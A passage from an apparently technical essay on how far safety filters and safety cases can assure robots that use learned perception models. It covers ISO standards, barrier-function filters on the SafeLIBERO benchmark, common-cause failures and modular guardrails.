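Ravichandran and colleagues come fairly close to this form for CORE when they state that 90% of trajectories will be safe, "subject to our calibration of the measurement function being safe". The sentence puts the number next to the premise that is most likely to fail, which few papers on semantic filters do. But on its own, it doesn't specify where the calibration applies or how long a trajectory may be.

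A fuller version is: "If the model detects an unsafe region with probability at least 75% in each new observation, regardless of earlier misses, if the area within 4 m of the start is safe, and if no update reclassifies the robot's position as unsafe, then the calculated probability of entering an undetected unsafe region during one approach is at most 10%." This is clumsy, but a site manager could check most of it.

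Overclaims often come from evidence that is sound but concerns something narrower. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model at the design stage to turn the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 into a rule that engineers can check. The robot may continue only if

distance to the person ≥ maximum relative speed × total delay + 1.5 × braking distance

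Two computers of the same type then apply the rule independently, each with its own person detector. When one restarts after a serious fault, which takes about 40 seconds, the other keeps running, and the paper concludes that "safety is never compromised".

For this rule, the experiments measured delays and recovery from faults, but not how often the detectors missed a person. If both detectors miss a worker who is half hidden by a machine, both computers let the robot continue. The paper gives 57.66 ms as the worst-case delay, but this should be reported as the longest delay in a test of more than 10,000 cycles. Even if the cycles were independent, a test of 10,000 would be compatible with longer delays in up to 3 of every 10,000 cycles, or about one every two minutes at 35 ms per cycle. The paper's conclusion makes a weaker claim than its title, describing the architecture as "inspired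 by" the standard's requirements and stating that the work does not claim full certification.

| Overclaim | What the evidence may support |
|---|---|
| The robot is guaranteed safe | The robot stays in Ŝ if the listed premises hold |
| Zero safety violations | The robot violated none of the constraints that its own software generated in the test |
| The perception system is formally verified | The controller is safe for every perception error within an assumed bound |
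| The robot complies with ISO 13849-1 | The computer and brakes reach a stated performance level |
| Safe in any environment | Tests in the listed places found a stated number of failures |

### Published patterns

Developers can use published, reusable parts of safety arguments, called patterns. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two for cars controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and spoken or written instructions into driving actions. One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling it to reverse without looking behind it. The other supports the claim that the car accepts suitable instructions. Each pattern splits its claim by driving situation, such as changing lanes or waiting at an intersection.

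Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator. They began with a standard hazard analysis and added "safe events", situations where an instruction is harmless and the car should follow it. The warehouse argument could use the same idea, since a robot that never leaves its parking bay would satisfy all the safety claims. Another claim could require the robot to complete a stated share of trips through clear aisles, which would expose ghost hazards.

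The SimLingo case is weaker on perception. Its top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe", with no figure, and one of its goals is that SimLingo processes camera information properly. That goal covers what the warehouse argument splits into sub-claims 1 and 2, and "properly" sets no bound that a test result could exceed. The published procedure ends with a search of the system's documentation for evidence supporting each lowest-level claim. It has no separate step for seeking defeaters, though analysts can correct weaknesses they notice in a pattern. The case does state clearly that it applies to a simulator, which keeps readers from extending it to a real road.

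*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The component only has to detect pedestrians, so its developers can specify its task much more exactly than "find whatever is dangerous here". A safety case for a component still needs an argument of the kind Salay and colleagues describe to support a claim about the whole vehicle.

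Among more general methods, Yu and colleagues mention the BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues published in 2025 for AI safety cases, and AMLAS, guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. These methods help a developer organise a case and notice missing parts, but the developer still has to supply the evidence.

Lee and colleagues add patterns for AI systems whose correct behaviour nobody can define exactly. One is to argue that the new system is no worse than the one it replaces. A warehouse could compare how often the robot and hand-pushed trolleys enter coned-off areas. This avoids a dispute over the acceptable rate, but it supports a safety claim only if the old practice was safe, and that practice may never have been assessed for safety.

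### What a filter contributes to certification

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, ask what a filter can contribute under industrial safety standards. They find two roles for it. A filter monitors a learned controller and intervenes before the machine leaves the safe set, as guidance on AI and functional safety recommends. It also reduces risk, which they write as a product that has to stay below an acceptance limit:

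risk = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(H)

R is the rate of hazardous behaviour, P(E) the probability that such behaviour leads to a critical event, P(C) the probability that nothing can then control the event, and P(H) the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. The filter acts mainly on P(C). In the ideal case, it reduces P(C), and therefore the risk, to zero.

Suppose a learned controller heads for a forbidden area once every ten hours, half of these cases become critical, and 2% of uncontrolled critical events cause severe harm. Without a filter or any other protection, the rate is one severe accident per 1,000 hours. With an ideal filter, it is zero. If the perception model misses the hazard in 15% of critical events, P(C) is at least 0.15 however good the filter is, and the rate is at least one severe accident per 6,700 hours or so.

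According to Hess and colleagues, the ideal case requires that the analyst know the harmful states, the disturbances and the machine's limits completely, and that the machine measure them accurately. Their analysis assumes exact knowledge of the harmful states. In their example, a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 3.6 m to stop. The simplest filter lets it continue until exactly that distance remains. If the obstacle is 1 m nearer than the vehicle's map shows, the vehicle brakes fully and still hits it at about 3.2 m/s.

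Hess and colleagues conclude that a filter enforces a specified safe set, but someone must still identify the hazards, define the operating conditions and check that the specification is complete. In the warehouse argument, the filter therefore supports sub-claims 4 and 5. They also expect filters to reduce testing, since one proof can cover a class of similar situations, but they acknowledge that how much is still an open question. Proving that a complicated machine can stay inside its safe set may take as much work as validating the controller.

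Safety standards differ in how well they suit a perception model. Classical functional safety standards deal with faults, while ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, also covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough. A warehouse robot is outside its scope, but the robot's developers could borrow the approach. ISO 13849-1 does apply to machinery controls, although DGUV reported that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for AI. Makers of industrial robots also have to consider ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025.

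ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, recommends continuous monitoring and a backup for learned components. This advice assumes that the monitor is more trustworthy than the component it monitors. That assumption is reasonable when a conventional filter supervises a learned controller. When a perception model supplies the safe set, however, the learned component is part of the supervisor, so the same arrangement gives less assurance than it seems to.

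EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 sets binding rules for the design and conformity assessment of machinery from January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires an outside body to help assess safety components whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, if they perform safety functions. A manufacturer of a robot with a perceived safe set would have to establish whether the perception model performs a safety function, and whether a model whose weights stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving. The manufacturer could instead assign the safety function to a laser scanner and present the semantic filter as an extra, but could not then count the spills and falls that only the filter would prevent as part of the safety case.

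## Whether the filter adds assurance when the safe set is learned

A sceptic can accept every theorem about the filter and still see no point in using it. On this view, a safety argument is no stronger than its weakest premise, and when a learned model supplies the safe set, the weakest premise is that the set is right. The proof concerns only the other premises, so it adds no assurance, and the robot is only as safe as its perception model.

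A filter can improve safety even when perception remains the weakest premise. Suppose perception fails on 10% of trips and the robot violates a correct safe set on another 5%, so 15% of trips are unsafe. A filter that always enforces the set lowers this to 10%. In general, a conclusion that needs several premises is at most as probable as the least probable of them, and can be less probable, so strengthening any of them can help.

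The learned set is the weakest premise in only some systems. It was the weakest in CORE, which had no enforcement failures in simulation. In tests on robot arms, many collisions instead happened because the barrier function left out the object in the gripper.

The proof can therefore add some assurance, but perception limits how much. Suppose a learned policy heads into a hazard on 20 of every 100 trips, and a simple controller without a proof enforces the perceived constraints 95% of the time.

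| Hazards that perception finds | Enforcement | Accidents per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | None | 20 |
| 85% | Simple controller | 3.85 |
| 85% | Filter that never fails | 3 |
| 95% | Simple controller | 1.95 |
| 95% | Filter that never fails | 1 |

With 85% detection, replacing the simple controller with a perfect filter prevents 0.85 accidents per 100 trips. Keeping the simple controller and raising detection to 95% prevents 1.9.

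### Three filters on one benchmark

*VLSA* introduced SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm must move objects on a table without hitting an added obstacle. Each of the 16 tasks has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the arm's path, and each version is run for 50 episodes. Three teams have used SafeLIBERO to test barrier-function filters on π0.5, a vision-language-action policy for robot arms.

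The vision-language model in the VLSA filter, GLM-4.5V, names only the most critical obstacle, and the software fits an ellipsoid to the measured points of that obstacle. A second ellipsoid represents the end of the arm, and the filter keeps the two apart.

KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead tracks every movable object and reads one of the policy's attention heads, a component that indicates which parts of the image influence the next action. The filter treats the object that receives the most attention as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object receives clearly more attention than the others, it treats them all as obstacles.

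Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, build a map of occupied space and protect the whole arm, including whatever it is holding.

| Filter | What chose the obstacles | Privileged information from the simulator | Episodes with a collision, unfiltered and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA | A vision-language model | None reported for obstacles | 82.9% and 31.1% |
| KNOWS, still obstacles | The policy's attention | In the comparison filter only | 82.3% and 27.4% |
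| KNOWS, moving obstacles | The policy's attention | In the comparison filter only | 76.3% and 26.9% |
| VLPSA | A map of occupied space | True labels replaced the vision-language model | 76.9% and 8.8% |

The VLSA figures are for movements that include rotation, and the KNOWS figures are averages over the four groups of tasks. The rows aren't directly comparable because Wilkinson and colleagues also changed the control rate and how they counted collisions.

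VLSA's theorem assumes that the model identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the end of the arm. The team attributes the remaining collisions mainly to misidentified obstacles, location errors, and ellipsoids that were too small. The software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre to remove stray depth readings, but this can also cut off real parts of an object. Links further up the arm, which the filter doesn't cover, may also have caused some collisions. The paper doesn't report how many collisions each cause produced.

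Wilkinson and colleagues reran the VLSA filter with the correct obstacle labels, and the arm still collided in 27.0% of episodes, so misidentification can't explain those collisions. When they left the held object out of their own filter, the arm collided in 23.3% of episodes, but only 8.8% when they included it. Including the held object therefore avoided most of the collisions seen without it, with no improvement in obstacle recognition.

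They attribute the collisions that remained with the full filter to obstacles the sensors never detected, held objects slipping in the gripper, and disturbances to the arm's movement from contact with the simulator's simplified shapes.

VLPSA had fewer collisions than the rerun VLSA filter, but it completed the task without a collision in 52.1% of episodes, compared with 54.4% for VLSA, a difference within the margin of error. In another 39.1% of its episodes, VLPSA avoided a collision but did not complete the task.

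The main comparison filter for KNOWS received the obstacle's true outline at the start of each episode but never updated it. When obstacles were still, this filter had collisions in 20.8% of episodes, fewer than KNOWS. When obstacles moved, it had collisions in 70.8%, about 44 percentage points more than KNOWS, a difference the paper's abstract gives as a 43% improvement. Fallible but current perception was therefore much safer for moving obstacles than a perfect outline that had gone out of date.

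The KNOWS paper lists unprotected arm links and perception errors as causes of the remaining collisions. The barrier function is described in the appendix as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. That understates the geometric result, since a positive value implies that a plane separates the two ellipsoids. But the filter enforces only a linear approximation of the barrier condition, and the paper does not bound how far the arm might deviate from its commands.

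### What the proof contributes

None of the three evaluations tested a simpler controller with the same perceived obstacles. The results show that perception and a filter together prevent many collisions, but not how much of the benefit depends on the barrier function or its proof. The unfiltered policy had no separate map of obstacles, so a crude rule for stopping near mapped obstacles might have achieved a good part of the improvement.

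Explicit constraints do make faults easier to locate. If the arm hits a cup while ĥ stays positive, engineers know to check the perceived set, the position estimate and the parts of the robot that ĥ covers. This helped in the held-object case, where adding the missing geometry removed more than half of the collisions. A policy trained to map images to actions gives engineers no comparable list of things to check.

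The theorem also holds for any nominal command, so a developer can replace the policy without proving the filter's safety again. KNOWS loses part of this advantage because it depends on the policy's attention. The team chose the attention head using four episodes with π0.5 and would have to check that choice again for another policy.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the effect of formal language. The VLSA paper claims "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees" in its introduction, although the arm collided in almost a third of the episodes with the filter. A reader who misses the theorem's assumptions may take more risks with a filtered robot than with an unfiltered one. At VLSA's measured rates, the robot would collide in about 83 of 100 tasks without the filter and 31 with it. If the operator felt safe enough to assign the filtered robot 300 tasks, it would collide in about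 93 of them. None of the three papers studied how people responded to such claims.

### When the policy and the filter fail together

A filter helps only when it works in the situations where the policy makes a mistake. Suppose the policy heads for an obstacle in 20% of runs and the filter overlooks the obstacle in 10% of all runs. The robot then hits something in 2% of runs if these errors are independent, but in 10% if the filter's misses all occur in runs where the policy is wrong.

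Shared cameras can cause such common-cause failures. A glass jug may be almost invisible in the image, so the policy moves the arm into it and the filter marks no obstacle there. VLSA uses different models for the policy and the filter, but both depend on camera images. Wilkinson and colleagues used two laser scanners as well as two stereo cameras to build the map for their real arm. A laser scanner can detect a box that the policy fails to recognise, although it may also miss clear glass.

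In KNOWS, the policy and the filter share a model as well as images. If the policy mistakes a milk carton for the bowl it should pick up, the attention head may also point to the carton, and the filter then removes the carton from its list of obstacles. The paper provides indirect evidence that the policy and the attention head can fail together. In 80 episodes that used a different filter, a randomly chosen success had higher attention to the correct object early in the task than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time.

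The paper presents this as a useful warning signal, and it could be one. But this pattern also suggests that the filter identifies the target least reliably when the policy is doing badly. Treating everything as an obstacle when attention is spread out protects against uncertainty, but it does not help when attention is focused on the wrong object.

A second filter doesn't protect against mapping errors if it uses the same map as the first. In *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026), one filter plans a safe path for a walking robot and another corrects its velocity in real time. The correction helps when the planned path becomes unsafe before the next plan is ready. However, both filters use one map built from laser or depth points. The mapping software removes the ground plane and gives little weight to isolated points. If this processing erased a thin cable on the floor,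 neither filter would steer the robot around it.

### How interventions affect the policy

A filter can also create situations that the policy hasn't learned to handle. If it moves an arm up and over a box, the camera may view the table from a height that is rare in the policy's training data. VLSA reports that some arms avoided the obstacle and then failed to return to the task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. They tested two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs for each combination of task, policy and training method. The filter located the obstacle with a detector and a depth camera and fitted an ellipsoid to it, much as VLSA does.

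| Policy and training | Avoided collisions | Completed the sponge task | Completed the drawer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| π0.5, ordinary demonstrations, filter | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| π0.5, varied paths, filter | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, paths around obstacles, filter | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 35% | 70% |
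| GR00T, ordinary demonstrations, filter | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Every task completed without the filter involved a collision, so the filter increased the number completed safely. But with the filter, π0.5 completed almost no tasks. Training on demonstrations that took curved or offset routes to the goal restored most of its ability to complete them, even though the demonstrations contained no obstacles and the training set was no larger.

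Huang and colleagues prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to the situations the filtered robot will encounter, provided the new data are closer to those situations than the old data were. The proof is simple, but the result is hard to apply precisely because nobody knows what those situations are until the robot runs with the filter. In practice, they vary the routes and hope to cover most of the situations.

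None of the 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles, including those with GR00T, had a collision. If the runs were independent, the true collision rate would be at most about 1.2% at 95% confidence. This result is far better than VLSA's in simulation, perhaps because the runs covered only two tasks and the obstacles came from a known range.

An intervention can affect safety as well as task completion. A policy disrupted by an intervention may propose dangerous movements more often, which raises R, the rate of hazardous behaviour in the formula of Hess and colleagues. If a filter stops 85% of dangerous movements but they become three times as frequent, the risk falls to 45% of its original level, not 15%. Interventions can also move cameras to untested viewpoints, as noted for Li and colleagues' drone.

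### The case for separate guardrails

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that a robot needs safety mechanisms outside the model that controls it. Training can make a model's usual behaviour safer, but if the model fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing else checks its decision before the robot acts. A collision filter provides a separate check but can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. A model that can detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision. They therefore propose both a decision gate, which can reject a plan, and an action gate, which can change a movement.

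Those who favour building safety into the model can reply that training changes what the robot tries to do, whereas a filter only corrects it afterwards. Kim and colleagues agree that such training helps but argue that it can't guarantee safe actions. The results of Huang and colleagues support both points. Without a filter, π0.5 avoided familiar obstacles in none of its runs after ordinary training and in 80% after training on varied paths. The model trained on varied paths avoided unfamiliar obstacles in 50% of runs without the filter, and avoided both kinds in every run with it.

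A harder objection is that the guardrail may not be independent of the model it checks. Kim and colleagues want the two to share no parameters or training objectives, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is difficult when the guardrail is a large model, because models from different companies may have learned from the same data. They call for ways to measure the risk that both models fail together, but don't supply any.

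The paper warns that separate gates may each apply their strictest rule and leave the robot unable to act. To prevent this, the decision gate can approve a plan on condition that the action gate can maintain the required distances. This avoids unnecessary stops, but if the action gate wrongly reports that it can maintain those distances, both checks may fail. The paper illustrates its architecture with examples and does not test it experimentally.

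In one of those examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan as a child walks towards its path. The action gate increases the required distance from 0.3 m, which is enough to avoid a collision, to 1.0 m because of the heat. If the software failed to recognise the heat, the 0.3 m limit could still apply, as long as a separate sensor located the child.

### Three ways to use the model's output

Suppose G is a set of states that keeps the robot clear of surfaces measured by a laser scanner, and L is the set that the learned model permits. A designer can use L in three ways:

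- **Learned set alone:** Ŝ = L. The model both adds forbidden regions and approves safe ones.
- **Tighten-only:** Ŝ = G ∩ L. The model can forbid more states, but it can't permit a state outside G.
- **Veto-only:** the model accepts or rejects each plan and has no influence on the boundaries of the safe set.

If the model fails completely, it may permit everything, as when it returns an empty list of hazards, or it may forbid everything.

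| Design | If the model permits everything | If the model forbids everything |
|---|---|---|
| Learned set alone | No claim about S survives | The robot is outside Ŝ and the proof no longer applies |
| Tighten-only | The robot stays in G | The robot stays in G if G has priority, but may do no useful work |
| Veto-only | Only the guarantees of other layers survive | The robot starts no new plan, which is safe if waiting is safe |

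The tighten-only design needs a rule for conflicts, because the combined constraints may be infeasible if L suddenly excludes the robot's position. The designer can allow slack only on the model's constraint:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + ps² over u and s, subject to ḣ_G ≥ −α(h_G), ḣ_L ≥ −α(h_L) − s and s ≥ 0

Here h_G and h_L are the barrier functions for the two sets. If there is always a command that satisfies the geometric constraint, the program has a solution whatever the model outputs, so the robot stays in G even if that output is late, missing or nonsensical. To avoid unnecessary slack, the software can first find the smallest violation of L, as in the method of Chen and colleagues.

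The remaining guarantee covers only what the laser can measure, and G includes both a wet floor and the air above a laptop. None of the three designs retains any guarantee against hazards that only the model can recognise, so the sceptic is right about those hazards. If the laser scanner also fails, the guarantee about G is lost too.

A strict tighten-only rule also prevents useful contact. An arm can't pick up a banana if the banana is a permanent obstacle. To allow contact, Wilkinson and colleagues use a detector on their real arm to remove the target and its destination from the occupied map, and KNOWS exempts whatever the policy's attention indicates. In both systems, a learned component can therefore loosen a constraint.

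A designer could limit such exceptions by letting the model open only one small region around an object that a person has named, where the arm must move slowly and keep its contact force below a fixed limit. If the detector chose the wrong object, the arm could touch that object gently but could not swing through the rest of the scene at full speed.

### Measuring each component's contribution

To separate the filter's contribution from the model's, researchers could test a simple stopping rule and the barrier-function filter with three versions of the safe set: the true one, the true one with known errors added, and the learned one. The unfiltered policy would be the baseline, and all tests would use the same starting positions and random choices.

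Comparing the two controllers on the same set would show what the barrier function adds, and comparing the true and learned sets under the same controller would show the effect of perception errors. Researchers should also measure those errors along the paths that each controller produces, because an intervention can change what the cameras record.

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) ran part of this experiment in simulation, with a filter that predicts the results of an action instead of using a barrier function. The filter tries the policy's next movements in an exact copy of the simulator. If it predicts a violation, it tests 15 alternatives, then two simple retreats if none of the alternatives is safe. With exact information, the filter raised the share of safe π0.5 episodes from 70.5% to 94.0% on one group of tasks, LIBERO-10, and by 11.5 percentage points on the other, LIBERO-Spatial.

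Bolla then added errors to the object positions that the filter received. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, though the second loss was within the margin of error. This sensitivity may not carry over to a barrier-function filter, which can keep a safety margin. Moving an object by more than 5 mm also counted as a violation in these tests, so errors of a few millimetres mattered more than they would for a robot in a corridor.

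The median error was also a poor guide to how much of its gain the filter lost. A neural network that estimated positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for objects the robot was not supposed to move, but with its estimates the filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of its gain than with artificial errors of similar size. The network occasionally made much larger errors, especially for the objects the robot was handling. At a quarter of decisions, its estimates made a constraint appear already violated, so the filter could not detect a new violation of that constraint.

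The full experiment should count collisions in the simulator, not violations of ĥ, and use the same counting rule for every controller. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the simulator sometimes recorded a collision when simplified shapes touched but the visible objects did not. In their tests, the visible objects touched in 89% of the unfiltered policy's recorded collisions but only 41% of VLPSA's, so the raw count would have understated the filter's benefit.

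Matching the runs makes small differences easier to detect. In the invented example with 85% detection, the simple controller has accidents on 3.85% of trips and the filter on 3%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 7,200 separate runs of each controller. With matched runs, about 930 pairs would be enough if the filter never caused an accident that the simple controller avoided.

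Researchers could use the same pairs to detect common-cause failures by recording, for each starting condition, whether the unfiltered policy hits the obstacle and whether the perception model misses it. If the policy hits it in 20% of runs and the model misses it in 10%, independent errors would coincide in about 19 of 930 runs. If they coincided in 60, the model would be missing obstacles about three times as often as expected when the policy is heading for them.
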